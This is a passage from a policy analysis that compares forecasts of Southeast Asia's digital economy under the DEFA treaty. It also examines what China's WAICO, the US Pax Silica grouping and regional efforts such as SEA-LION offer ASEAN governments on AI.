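Google, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and Bain publish a separate estimate every year, and their latest looks much less optimistic. *South-east Asia digital economy to hit US$368 billion GMV in 2026* (Cher, 2026) reports growth of 17% from $315 billion in 2025 and a forecast of $1.1 trillion by 2035. The digital economy would have to grow from $368 billion in 2026 by 28% a year to reach $1 trillion in 2030, and by 53% a year to reach $2 trillion.

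But the two forecasts measure different things. The annual report uses gross merchandise value, the total value of what people buy through digital platforms. In Temasek's *e-Conomy SEA 2025 report* (2025), this covers e-commerce, food delivery, transport, travel and online media, but not financial services. BCG also counted telecoms, hardware, software and digital business in other industries.

| | BCG | Google, Temasek and Bain |
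|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The technology sector and digital business elsewhere | Sales through digital platforms |
| 2021 | $300–400 billion | $174 billion |
| 2026 | No figure | $368 billion |
| 2030 | $1–1.1 trillion without DEFA, up to $2 trillion with it | About $600 billion at the forecast growth rate |
| 2035 | No figure | $1.1 trillion |

The $1.65 trillion figure for digital financial transactions in Xinhua's *Southeast Asia digital economy to reach 368 bln USD in 2026* (2026) is the value of money moving through payment systems. Adding it to online sales would count many purchases twice.

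A fairer test uses BCG's own measure. Its trend forecast of $1 trillion in 2030 is plausible, because it implies growth of about 13% a year from the 2021 figure, which matches the rate that Google, Temasek and Bain now expect for online sales. If the digital economy followed that trend until the end of 2026, it would be worth around $650 billion. It would then be very unlikely to reach $2 trillion by 2030, because it would have to grow by more than 30% a year for four years, and DEFA would be in force for at most three and a half of them.

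The annual report's forecasting record is another reason for caution. Temasek's *e-Conomy SEA Report 2021* (2021) forecast online sales of about $360 billion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2030. The 2025 result was about 12% lower, even though the 2025 edition covered four more countries. At the growth rate now forecast, sales would pass $1 trillion in about 2034.

Repetition can make the $2 trillion estimate look better supported than it is. China Daily credits an Indonesian bank economist with BCG's estimate that DEFA would raise digital penetration from 14–15% to 26–28%. Xinhua's *Practical cooperation, digital ties chart China-ASEAN course for shared future* (2026) reports that the digital economy "is expected to reach" $2 trillion, but leaves out the condition that DEFA be ambitious and effective. The OECD's more modest estimate of the gain in trade is a more useful guide to the treaty itself.

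None of these forecasts isolates DEFA's effect on AI. The region's digital economy attracted $21 billion of funding in the first half of 2026, including $16 billion from two data-centre deals, according to Reuters. Investors decided to provide this funding before the ministers signed the treaty.

### What China offers

Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026) lists Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar among WAICO's founding members. The other six ASEAN members did not sign. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia and ten African countries among the other signatories.

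*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, which should give China more influence over it than other members. As far as is known, joining does not oblige a country to buy Chinese technology or adopt Chinese rules on AI.

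China and ASEAN have also planned a year of AI cooperation for 2027. They have held themed years before, including one on the digital economy in 2020. These usually consist of conferences, training and business events, which can lead to contracts but don't bind governments.

Chinese companies' services may matter more. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that a platform from the Chinese company Runjian uses drones and AI to monitor nearly 3,000 solar power sites in Malaysia. Runjian also lets companies in ASEAN use models and computing power in Nanning, in southern China, which is practical for small firms that can't afford their own AI chips. The claims about the benefits come from Runjian's marketing manager.

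### What the United States offers

The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of the minerals, chips and computing that AI needs. Singapore was one of its first signatories, in December 2025. The Lowy Institute cites both Pax Silica and WAICO in describing how AI governance is splitting into groups.

American influence comes mainly from chips. US companies design most of the advanced chips that data centres use for AI, and the US government can restrict where those chips go. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, after US officials became concerned that some were reaching China. DEFA can't help Malaysia get more chips, because the United States is not a party to it.

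Washington can also seek influence over its partners' other agreements. In a trade deal signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised to consult the United States before making any new digital trade agreement that would jeopardise essential US interests. The deal's future became uncertain in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that had led to it. Malaysia joined WAICO nine months after making the promise, so a government can accept American conditions and still cooperate with China.

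### Does DEFA give members more room to choose?

DEFA could give companies a wider choice of suppliers within ASEAN. If its data rule is strong, a hospital group in Vientiane could more easily use a diagnostic system that runs in Singapore or Malaysia, instead of one that needs a local data centre. The rule would not cover transfers to Nanning or Texas, which depend on national law and other treaties. But it could make those transfers easier if a Singaporean company received the hospital's records and national law let it forward them.

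The agreement could also help governments bargain. The Bennett School argues that ASEAN's influence comes from bringing the United States, China and India together on its own terms. A shared position would strengthen that influence. With a combined market of 680 million people, ASEAN's members might persuade a large AI company to disclose how it tests its models, which Laos can't do alone. But governments can attend ASEAN's meetings without accepting its terms. The split over WAICO also shows that members don't act together on AI, and DEFA is not known to require them to.

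Southeast Asian governments have choices beyond China and the United States. Dhanani (2026) writes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer countries that want to build up AI. A government can use one offer to get better terms on another, and it doesn't need DEFA to do so.

Southeast Asia would find it difficult to develop AI independently. Singapore leads work on SEA-LION, a family of open language models for the region's languages, but its developers have built recent versions on models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. This makes SEA-LION much cheaper to produce and gives the region a choice between two foreign suppliers. Training a comparable model from scratch would take computing power and money that DEFA is not known to provide.
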